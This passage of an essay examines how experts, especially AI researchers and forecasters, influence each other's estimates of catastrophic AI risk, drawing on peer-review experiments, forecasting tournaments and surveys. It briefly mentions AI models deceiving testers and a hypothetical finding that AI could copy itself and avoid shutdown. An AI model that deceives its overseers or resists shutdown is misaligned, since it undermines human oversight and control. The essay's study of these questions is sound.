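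Stelmakh and colleagues found no evidence that speaking first gave a reviewer extra influence, but reviewers' scores did move closer together during the discussion. The spread of scores for each paper fell by about a fifth. Reviewers who opened the discussion also tended to move towards the other reviewers' original average, and the gap between enthusiastic and critical openers shrank by about a quarter.

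The convergence is harder to interpret than the revisions in the medical experiment. ICML reviewers saw detailed reasons for each other's scores and had all read the authors' reply, so arguments and new information could explain the convergence even if merely learning that others disagreed had no effect. Agreement can also grow without anyone getting closer to the truth. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which pairs of doctors reviewed the quality of hospital care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them. If it had helped the doctors find the right answer, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

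The first speaker may have had no special influence partly because the reviewers had already committed themselves to a written opinion. The same kind of commitment made Deutsch and Gerard's students less likely to conform. But it could also stop reviewers from responding to good evidence, a problem psychologists call anchoring. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) looked for this problem in an experiment with 108 computer-science researchers, almost all of them doctoral students.

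Participants reviewed a fake paper about an AI tool for spotting untrustworthy products in online shops. Half of them saw an animated graph in which the tool worked well. The other half saw a frozen version that showed only a tiny improvement. After the second group had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, showed them the working animation and let them revise their scores. Blaming a technical fault was sensible because it gave reviewers no reason to punish the paper's authors.

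If people cling to their first opinion, the revised scores should have stayed below those of participants who had seen the correct graph from the start. The average score for the quality of the paper's evidence, rated from 1 to 4, rose from 1.91 to 2.39, about the same as the other group's 2.35. The average overall score, rated from 1 to 10, rose from 5.52 to 5.91, compared with 6.04 in the other group. That increase closed about three quarters of the gap, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

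The experiment could have missed moderate anchoring, because participants' scores varied more than Liu and colleagues had expected. It also measured a different kind of resistance than the medical experiment did, because participants never saw another reviewer's score and so could not follow a colleague or defend an opinion in front of one. The result suggests that computer scientists will abandon a written judgement when the evidence clearly changes, at least in private.

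### Why the results differ

The three experiments tested different things, which may explain why medical experts gave in to their colleagues about half the time while AI researchers appeared to hold firm. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested whether reviewers responded to others' scores at all, Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether the first speaker had more influence than everyone else, and Liu and colleagues tested whether people stuck to their own first score after a correction. The ICML reviewers had read everyone's reviews before the discussion began, so they could have been just as susceptible as the medical faculty and still shown no effect of who spoke first.

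Other evidence suggests that AI researchers do respond to each other. Liu and colleagues describe a study of the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology, in which a reviewer's final score depended largely on their first score and how far it was from the other reviewers' scores. The authors' replies had only a marginal effect. The study was not an experiment, so reviewers may have responded to each other's arguments rather than their scores.

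Reviewers there actually changed their scores much less often than those in the medical experiment. Only 13% of scores changed after the authors replied, and the figure was about 10% at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, in 2016. The medical reviewers were shown an apparently unanimous group that disagreed with them, and were then prompted to reconsider. In real peer review, reviewers often disagree with each other, so someone with an unusual opinion may find an ally, as some of Asch's students did. Many reviewers also never take part in the discussion.

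A researcher's position may therefore be closer to that of the medical faculty when almost everyone in the laboratory shares the same view of AI risk, and closer to that of an ICML reviewer when colleagues openly disagree.

### Who judges, and whom they know

Boudreau's review *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, revised in January 2026, covers 52 published experiments conducted in the real review processes of journals, conferences and funding agencies. He concludes that interventions often change how reviewers and authors behave but have little effect on the judgements themselves, which depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. He also thinks peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work.

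This pattern gives some support to the idea that expert judgement is hard to shift, and suggests that studies of social influence could miss a large part of how opinion forms in a laboratory. If judgements depend mostly on who is judging, hiring may affect a laboratory's average view of AI risk more than anything colleagues say to each other afterwards. However, few of these interventions were attempts to change reviewers' minds by telling them what others thought, so the pattern is only weak evidence about social influence in particular.

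In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE. They measured how closely each reviewer was connected to a manuscript's authors through co-authorship. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of the authors was one step away, a reviewer who shared a co-author with them was two steps away, and so on. Each step closer was associated with a score about 0.11 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4.

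Favouritism does not fully explain the pattern. Reviewers who were co-authors of the authors' co-authors gave higher scores than reviewers further away in the network, although neither group had much to gain from helping the authors. PLOS ONE also asks reviewers to judge only whether a paper is scientifically sound, so differing views about what is important should have mattered less than usual. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the reviewers belonged to "schools of thought", in which people who are close in the network share assumptions about contested scientific questions.

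The study cannot separate influence between co-authors from homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate. It also cannot show whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh. But judging the soundness of neuroscience papers is central to a neuroscientist's training, and reviewers' conclusions still varied with their place in the network, so training evidently does not make judgements independent of professional ties.

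This may also qualify the medical experiment's finding that discipline made no difference. Knowing that someone is a "data science researcher" reveals little about their assumptions. In AI, two people who both work on language models may belong to opposing schools of thought about whether we can learn anything about dangerous future systems from today's, and grouping them by discipline would hide that difference.

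### Judges and clinicians

A more direct test of whether training protects people is to give the same experts one task they trained for and one they did not. Dan Kahan, who criticised the experiments on climate consensus, and several colleagues came close to this in a 2016 study of 253 sitting American judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

Participants had to interpret laws in disputes with political overtones. In one, they had to decide whether leaving water containers in a desert broke a law against littering. Some participants read that the containers were for migrants crossing the border illegally, while others read that they were for construction workers, which should make no difference to what counts as litter. Among members of the public, the answer depended on how the details fitted a person's cultural values, and law students were only modestly less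 biased. Judges and lawyers mostly agreed with each other, whatever their values.

Yet when Kahan and his colleagues asked the same judges about the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana, the judges were as divided along cultural lines as the public. So it is unlikely that judges are simply unusually open-minded. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that legal training and experience protect judgement only when the problem calls for legal reasoning.

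The two tasks are not perfectly comparable. For the legal problems, the team randomly varied the details of the case and measured how the answers changed. For climate change and marijuana, they only asked for opinions, and judges with different values may have read different things about those subjects over the years. The study also tested political bias rather than the effect of learning what colleagues think. A judge could be unaffected by the politics of a littering case and still change her mind when she hears that three respected judges disagree with her.

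Damon Centola, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied how clinicians influence one another. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2023, 2,941 American clinicians diagnosed patients in written cases and recommended treatments. Some worked alone, while others belonged to online networks where they could see an anonymous summary of their contacts' answers and then revise their own. By the end, those in networks made fewer mistakes than those who worked alone. The clinicians with the worst first answers improved considerably, and those with the best did not get worse.

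This is much closer to how one would hope experts who know their own competence would behave. The clinicians were open to influence, but those who were wrong changed their answers more than those who were right. The medical faculty in the grant experiment showed no such difference, perhaps because the clinical cases had established right answers and the grant proposals did not. A clinician who knows the treatment guidelines has more reason to stand firm than a reviewer who is guessing at the promise of a new idea.

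An earlier experiment by Centola, from 2021, also complicates the lesson from the judges. Clinicians watched an actor describe symptoms of heart trouble, and they recommended worse treatment when the patient was a Black woman than when the patient was a white man with the same symptoms. Reconsidering the case alone did not significantly reduce the bias, but exchanging answers with colleagues removed it. Clinicians routinely assess chest pain, so training for a task does not always prevent bias in it, and the opinions of other experts can sometimes correct that bias.

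The findings on judges and clinicians suggest that experts best resist outside influence on tasks they have practised, where their profession agrees on what a good answer looks like and they can find out when they are wrong. On other tasks, they may be no more resistant than other educated people.

### Is forecasting AI risk part of a machine-learning researcher's job?

Some questions about AI safety fall within machine-learning researchers' expertise. A researcher can judge whether an experiment in which a model deceived its testers was well designed, whether the result is likely to hold for larger models, and whether a proposed training method would fix the problem. She has done similar work many times and often learns within days whether she was right. If a colleague tells her that the experiment is worthless, she can check the details herself, and she has a good chance of resisting the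 opinion if it is mistaken.

The probability of a catastrophe also depends on questions that an AI researcher's training barely covers. Suppose a catastrophe would require companies to build AI systems far more capable than people, those systems to pursue goals that nobody intended, and society to fail to stop them. One researcher gives these steps probabilities of 80%, 25% and 25%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying them gives 5%. Her colleague agrees about the first two steps but gives the third a probability of 5%, which brings his total to 1%. Her estimate is five times his, although they disagree only about whether society would stop the systems.

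Knowing how to train a neural network helps most with the second step and to some extent with the first. The third depends on how companies, governments and armies would behave in a situation that has never occurred, so no one has practice estimating it, and the result would come too late for anyone to learn from it and do better.

AI Impacts' survey results fit this, because people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the usual median estimate, and answers may depend heavily on the question's format. Judges would not be exercising much professional skill if they applied a law differently depending on the answer format. The wide disagreement among AI researchers is weaker evidence, because experts often disagree about things they are trained to judge. Reviewers at PLOS ONE agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, even though they were assessing finished papers in their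 own field.

Machine-learning researchers may know more about AI risk than anyone else does, which is a good reason to ask them. But their advantage over the public covers only part of the question, and the studies of judges suggest that resisting other people's opinions depends on practice at answering the whole of it. Some safety researchers may be getting that practice on narrower questions. A researcher who regularly predicts how often new models will deceive their testers, and then finds out, is building a track record that could justify keeping her view when her colleagues disagree.

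Deciding how much priority safety research deserves is quite similar to scoring a grant proposal, since both involve judging the promise of work that nobody has done yet. The medical experiment is therefore more relevant to priorities than to estimates of extinction risk, and it suggests that other experts' opinions would moderately influence the priority researchers give to safety. Whether to speak up is a decision about how to act, so anonymous scores on a website provide almost no evidence about researchers' willingness to do it.

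If resistance depends on the task, the same researcher should respond differently to the same amount of disagreement on different kinds of question. An experiment could ask machine-learning researchers to predict the result of an unpublished technical study and to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. It could then show a random half of them their colleagues' answers and measure how far they moved on each question, compared with those who saw nothing. Real answers would work as well as invented ones and would not mislead anyone about what the field thinks. Researchers should move a smaller share of the way towards their colleagues on the technical question, and those who do move should mostly be the ones who were wrong.

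AI researchers might not change their views on catastrophic AI risk much in response to other experts. On questions outside the law, the judges in Kahan's study agreed with people who shared their values rather than with whoever spoke to them. AI researchers who have joined one side of the debate could similarly resist the other side's opinions while remaining open to their own side's. Superforecasters barely changed their low estimates of AI risk after weeks of argument with more worried experts, so this resistance does not require technical training.

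## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk argued for weeks

Superforecasters kept their low estimates of AI risk through two projects in which they debated at length with more worried people, many of whom worked on AI. Both projects offered participants money to take part. Few participants were typical machine-learning researchers, so the results are indirect evidence about the field, but they show what can happen when capable people with opposing views learn what the other side thinks and why.

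### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They estimated the likelihood of various threats to humanity, explained their reasoning to each other, and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments.

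Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these medians from the tournament:

| By 2100, AI causes | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence as ideal statistical reasoners would. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when no result will soon show they were wrong.

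Karger and colleagues point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when events could prove them wrong. This could be innocent, since someone may honestly expect AI to be fairly safe until it becomes much more capable. But the same participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, which that expectation doesn't explain as well. One participant, Peter McCluskey, later wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum where concern about AI is common, that he had almost forgotten that smart people could regard recent progress as hype, and he wasn't ready to argue with them.

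### A second attempt

Some readers thought the tournament was not a fair test of persuasion. Damien Laird wrote that discussion within the teams had tailed off. Scott Alexander, who compiled the 2015 list of worried AI researchers, suspected that many participants had never come across the arguments about extinction. He doubted that a couple of months was long enough to absorb them while also debating many other questions. McCluskey had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the organisers say the specialists included well-published AI researchers from leading universities and companies.

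The second project, which ran in April and May 2023, was partly a response to these criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited only 22 people:

- **Eleven sceptics.** All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists.
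- **Eleven concerned participants.** These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The team expected each of them to put the risk above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

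The sceptics began by reading essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's views. Moderators joined most calls. The two groups also debated on an online forum, and most sceptics attended question sessions with experts from organisations including Google DeepMind. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

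The estimates hardly converged:

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding a sixth increase that only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it is hard to say that they moved towards the concerned group at all. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, their susceptibility to that group would be close to zero.

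Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but much of the change had little to do with the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take the risks more seriously. Three of the six cited policy responses. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no explanation.

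One participant who cited policy lowered their estimate of the risk from 60% to 30%, partly because concern about AI had spread, "currently culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures." This was probably the Center for AI Safety's statement, which appeared the day before the project ended. Someone who already agreed with Hinton and Bengio would learn little about AI from their signatures, but could reasonably conclude that governments were now more likely to act. So a prominent warning can lower some people's estimates of the risk, which is another reason AI Impacts' surveys might have shown no overall rise after the statement.

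The project had no comparison group that made forecasts over the same two months without debating, so the debates may have had effects that the news offset. For example, GPT-4 could have worried some sceptics while the debates reassured them.

### Why understanding did not lead to agreement

At the end of the project, participants wrote down the three best arguments for each side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group's summary of its opponents' case was close to the opponents' own. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, but one sceptic and three concerned participants were not. Some complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

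Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in one part of their report and "strong" evidence in another. "Moderate" seems more accurate for a study of 22 people. They also acknowledge that people may be able to summarise an argument without fully understanding it.

A deeper source of disagreement was what each group assumed would happen by default. Sceptics tended to think that humanity would die out only if many things went wrong, while concerned participants tended to think that it would survive only if many things went right. Two people starting from these different assumptions could both calculate correctly and end up more than a hundredfold apart. To use invented numbers, if five things must all go wrong and each has a 30% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 0.2%. If three things must all go right and each has a 90%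 chance, the risk is about 27%.

The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics doubted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. Concerned participants thought past trends were a poor guide to a technology that could change the world radically. Neither approach is obviously right, and both groups knew their own could fail. But someone who distrusts how her opponents reason has less reason to move towards their conclusions. Similarly, the friends in Elga's example did not regard each other as peers on abortion.

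The sceptics and the concerned group agreed more about the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The median estimates of the chance of at least one severe outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, were 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among concerned participants.

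A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected to the focus on extinction. The commenter mostly agreed with the concerned group but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. The objection is fair, but the wording explains only part of the gap. When participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was still 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the other group.

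The groups may have disagreed more about how likely the risks were than about what to prioritise. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A study that measured only risk estimates could therefore miss agreement on how much safety work matters.

### Whose change of mind would matter

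The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly events that might happen by 2030 and would change someone's estimate of the risk. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think the risk was if it happened.

To compare these questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used the "value of information", which is how much a person can expect to learn about the risk from finding out the answer. An event has a high value if it is reasonably likely to happen and would change the person's estimate a lot. The measure starts from how uncertain someone is when they give a catastrophe a probability of p:

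uncertainty(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

This is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%. If q is the chance that the event happens, then

value of information = uncertainty(estimate now) − q × uncertainty(estimate if it happens) − (1 − q) × uncertainty(estimate if it does not).

For example, a concerned participant with the alias Riley put the risk at 30%. Riley saw a 20% chance that several leading safety researchers would become much less worried, and would lower the estimate to 15% if they did. If they didn't, Riley's estimate would have to rise to about 34% to keep the weighted average at 30% (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 33.75 = 30). Rosenberg and colleagues calculated all the "did not happen" figures this way instead of asking participants for them.

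Finding out whether the event had happened would remove, on average, only 2.4% of Riley's uncertainty, but the median concerned participant had no better question among those due to be answered by 2030. The sceptics' best question was also about people like themselves changing their minds.

The exact events were:

- **Superforecasters become more worried.** In 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more.
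- **Alignment researchers become less worried.** By 2030, at least three of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah say that their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 has halved.

| Event and group | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters more worried: sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
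| Superforecasters more worried: concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers less worried: sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Alignment researchers less worried: concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |

(Each figure is a group's median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.)

If superforecasters became more worried, raising their median estimate to 5% or more, the sceptics' median estimate would be 1%. That is 50 times higher than if superforecasters did not become more worried, but it is still below the superforecasters' median, so the sceptics did not expect simply to adopt their peers' estimate. Nine of the eleven sceptics were also in the superforecaster group, so they were partly predicting their own future opinions.

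The sceptics' median estimate would also rise to 1% if METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics treated a change of mind among superforecasters as roughly as alarming as this direct demonstration of dangerous abilities. They also thought the change of mind was more likely to happen (5% compared with 1%).

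The event behind the zero in the table would bring alignment researchers closer to the sceptics, who already thought them far too worried. The zero therefore doesn't show that sceptics ignore these researchers. A better test would have been to ask what the sceptics would do if the researchers' estimates doubled. The concerned group did give some weight to the other side, since their median was higher if superforecasters became more worried than if they did not.

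Trusting different people can also push the groups further apart. Of all the events, finding out whether alignment researchers had become less worried would increase disagreement the most on average. Riley's estimate was 30%, while a sceptic with the alias Claire gave one in a billion and would not change herSelf-assigned probability in either case. If the researchers became less worried, the gap between Riley and Claire would shrink to 15 percentage points. If they did not, which both forecasters thought more likely, it would grow to about 34.

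### Evidence or approval?

Rosenberg and colleagues consider two explanations for why people cared so much about their peers' views. One is normative influence, which they describe as deferring to social or intellectual peers. This description is broader than conforming to gain approval, because people can also defer to someone because she is likely to be right. They think the other explanation, informational influence, is more likely. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen surprising new evidence that would convince you too.

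Their preference is reasonable, because someone predicting what she will believe in seven years has little approval to gain from her answer. The informational explanation also fits the differences between the groups, since people expect to react like others who reason as they do.

But conditional forecasts cannot settle the matter. Consider three sceptics who all say that their estimate would be 1% if superforecasters became more worried:

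- Gina thinks this would happen only if AI had already killed many people. She would reach 1% after such an event even if she never heard what other forecasters thought.
- Hugo would take the other forecasters' opinions as evidence in themselves, even if he had seen the same news as they had and found it unconvincing.
- Ivan would feel foolish if he were the last forecaster at 0.1%.

Only Hugo and Ivan would be responding to other people's opinions. Gina is forecasting the news, and would change her mind because of the evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that their question didn't specify whether participants should estimate the effect of the event alone or also account for everything else it would reveal about the world in 2030. Most seem to have done the latter.

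More detailed questions could distinguish Gina from the other two. Participants could estimate the risk in two scenarios where METR has found nothing alarming, one in which superforecasters have become more worried and one in which their views have not changed. Gina would give the same estimate in both. Ivan would be harder to identify, since few people predict that they will change their minds to avoid looking foolish.

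People are also not very good at predicting how they will respond to events. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates within weeks because of policy responses. Their forecasts depended on how long they had thought about the question. In answers that took about ten minutes, the concerned group's median risk after a pair of disasters in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people was 37%. When participants spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than their original estimate. Some may have decided that early disasters would prompt governments to act.

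It is therefore still uncertain how sceptics will respond if superforecasters become more worried. The institute could find out by asking the same people again in 2030, when most of these questions resolve. It would help to record each person's view before they see the other forecasters' latest estimates.

### How far this applies to AI researchers

The project's participants were probably harder to persuade than most people. To qualify, the sceptics had to still put the risk of extinction below 1% after taking part in a four-month tournament, which excluded anyone the tournament had convinced. The concerned participants included people who work on AI safety, and the team chose them partly because they could present the case for concern clearly. People who had heard fewer of the arguments might have changed their views more.

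The design may also have encouraged participants to stay loyal to their side. They belonged to a "sceptic" or "concerned" group throughout, and some wrote about the two groups as teams. After weeks as one of eleven sceptics, a person might be reluctant to say the other team was right. But the organisers rewarded collaboration more than victory and stepped in when discussions became combative.

The larger problem with using these results to understand how AI researchers influence each other is that only two of the eleven sceptics were specialists of any kind. Many AI researchers who doubt the risk of extinction build AI systems for a living, and would answer a safety researcher with technical objections. The project shows that generalist forecasters can resist persuasion by AI safety experts for weeks. A debate between two groups of machine-learning researchers might go differently, because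 they share more background knowledge and could settle some disagreements by running an experiment.

Both projects are also old by the standards of AI. In the tournament, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2035. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that AI systems were good enough to do so in 2025. The estimates of 0.12% and 20% come from 22 people in May 2023, and either group may have quite different views now.

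### Presenting the arguments to AI researchers

In other studies, AI researchers themselves heard arguments about AI risk, though much more briefly. In March 2022, Vael Gates, whose talk did well in the ranking of safety materials, interviewed around 100 AI experts. Gates presented standard arguments for existential risk from AI and asked for their reactions.

Interviews like these are good at revealing people's objections, but less good at measuring influence. A researcher may sound more sympathetic to an argument when the person who has just explained it is waiting for a reply. Without a comparison group, we also can't know whether a later change of mind came from the interview or from ChatGPT, which was released that November.

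Severin Field used these objections in a survey of 111 AI experts, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He transcribed 42 of Gates's interviews, used the AI model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and turned the nine most common into statements for participants to rate. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, 42% that human-level AI for science is too far away to worry about, and 35% that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Like the superforecasters, many respondents who thought the risks were overstated still wanted the field to take them seriously.

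(Field defined the technology in the second statement as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is a higher bar than "human-level" suggests.)

Field describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think the risks are overstated and that an off switch will work. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. He thinks these worldviews help explain why the short passages he assigned had no clear effect, although that part of the survey was small. Some participants rejected the passages for reasons similar to those of the sceptical forecasters. One complained that a text extrapolated "naively from a graph", and another wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

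He also suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, but the link he found between familiarity and concern was weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

About ten safety researchers could have produced much of this correlation. They know the terms from their work, and their agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. Most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field ran the survey. They may have become worried by reading the literature or spending time with other worried people, or they may have been worried before they applied. A correlation among the other hundred or so participants would be much better evidence that knowing the literature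 makes people worry.

### Who changed their minds at Harvard

The survey at Harvard in March 2026 is more encouraging about whether arguments can change minds. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. Soares then took audience questions. He and Kestin wrote up the results together, so the speaker helped evaluate the event.

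Among the 89 attendees whose answers could be matched, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, a smaller change than the median's rise from 50% to 70%. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and moving from one range to the next in the middle of the scale counted as 20 percentage points. Most of them (61%) chose the same range both times.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks down the changes by how much people had heard or read about the arguments beforehand:

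| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other attendee had heard nothing about the arguments.)

The well-informed attendees changed their estimates less even though the groups had similar estimates before the event, so greater initial worry does not explain the difference. They may have already heard most of the arguments. But they probably also knew Soares's opinion already, so the pattern would look much the same if newcomers were responding to his opinion rather than his arguments. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when some may have realised how much they had not known.

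The "expert" row provides very little evidence about AI researchers, because the ten people in it rated their own knowledge of the arguments and nobody checked whether they worked on AI. Only eight people in the whole sample were faculty members or academic researchers in any subject.

The Harvard audience seems far more open to persuasion than the sceptical forecasters partly because the change is measured in percentage points. Going from 50.5% to 56.9% raises the odds of a catastrophe by a factor of about 1.3. The same factor would take a sceptic from 0.10% to only 0.13%, which is close to the change in the sceptics' median over eight weeks. An argument that noticeably changes an undecided person's estimate can have almost no visible effect on the estimate of someone who starts out nearly certain.

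The attendees' priorities had less room to change, since 93% already agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. They answered anonymously, but may still have felt that they ought to sound worried right after an hour of discussion about extinction, and no one surveyed them again weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

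In all these studies, participants encountered other people's opinions together with arguments or news. None showed a random group of AI researchers their colleagues' risk estimates without the reasoning behind them. The 2026 survey of 272 AI experts came closer, but its participants also saw their peers' reasoning before revising their ratings.

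## Deference among people who work on AI safety

The worried participants in the 2023 debates expected their own estimates to fall sharply if several leading alignment researchers became less worried. They may simply have trusted those researchers to notice new evidence first. But some people who work on AI safety suspect that much of the agreement in their community comes from deference, which means adopting another person's judgement instead of relying on one's own.

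### Whose forecasts people rely on

An October 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, was about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, such as matching humans at most kinds of work. The author noticed that many people could name a date but few explained how they arrived at it. Everyone might be treating everyone else's date as separate evidence when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". People would then be too confident, and groups of friends could settle on similar dates for no good reason.

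One reader replied with an example from 2018, when over a dozen people had said that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. They believed it because clever people they trusted had said so, and the claim originally came from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. He turned out to be right about a year later, but the others were all repeating his forecast rather than reaching the same conclusion independently.

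The post also invited readers to take a survey, and 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong did. They named, in order, the three people or sources they deferred to most on timelines. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report that forecast AI progress from the computing power that human-level AI might need. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI; Paul Christiano; Holden Karnofsky; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI since the early 2000s. Weighting first choices more heavily than second and third choices changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

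The organisers then grouped sources that relied on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in a cluster named after Open Philanthropy, so three of the five most-named people counted as roughly one source. Kokotajlo had a cluster to himself, though another forum user recalls Kokotajlo saying in a 2022 talk that his forecast built on Cotra's work.

One of the organisers had expected respondents to rely more on AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers than they did. On this question, respondents seem to have deferred to a few well-known individuals rather than to the wider field of machine learning.

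The organisers suspected that the survey understated deference. Someone who named a less famous person may have been relying on a forecast that originally came from Cotra or Yudkowsky. People also like to think they have worked things out for themselves, even when they answer anonymously. One respondent thought they had probably listed their own view, but admitted that what they really had was confusion, strong intuitions and beliefs picked up from the people around them.

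The survey is now four years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it. Its respondents were forum users, who may or may not have worked on AI, and they chose to take part after reading a post about the dangers of hidden deference. The survey asked about AI timelines rather than risk, and a person could accept Cotra's timelines while disagreeing with her about the risk.

Later statements by two of the people named most often suggest that the people others defer to have changed. Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and to engineers there and at METR. She thinks they understand the important arguments as well as she does and have much more hands-on experience with the best AI systems.

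Kokotajlo also partly defers to Greenblatt, as he explains in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which he wrote with Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. They forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than lose AI for coding. Their simplest method uses "coding uplift", how many times faster AI makes programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thinks uplift is about 2 now and would have to reach 20 to reach that point. He reads surveys of Anthropic's staff as suggesting a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he uses 5 out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions.

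Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 15 months at the faster rate and 21 months at the slower one, so deference delays Kokotajlo's forecast by about six months in this version of the model. Someone who consults both Cotra and Kokotajlo may therefore be partly counting Greenblatt's view twice. Both have openly said that they rely partly on Greenblatt, so a careful reader can allow for the overlap.

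### Reporting an independent impression

The usual remedy is for people to state their independent impression separately from their "all-things-considered" view. People can consider others' arguments when forming an independent impression, but they give no weight to the mere fact that others hold an opinion. They give that fact some weight in an all-things-considered view. *Independent impression*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to a user of the blog Overcoming Bias, who complained that there was no accepted term for what people thought before factoring in others' opinions.

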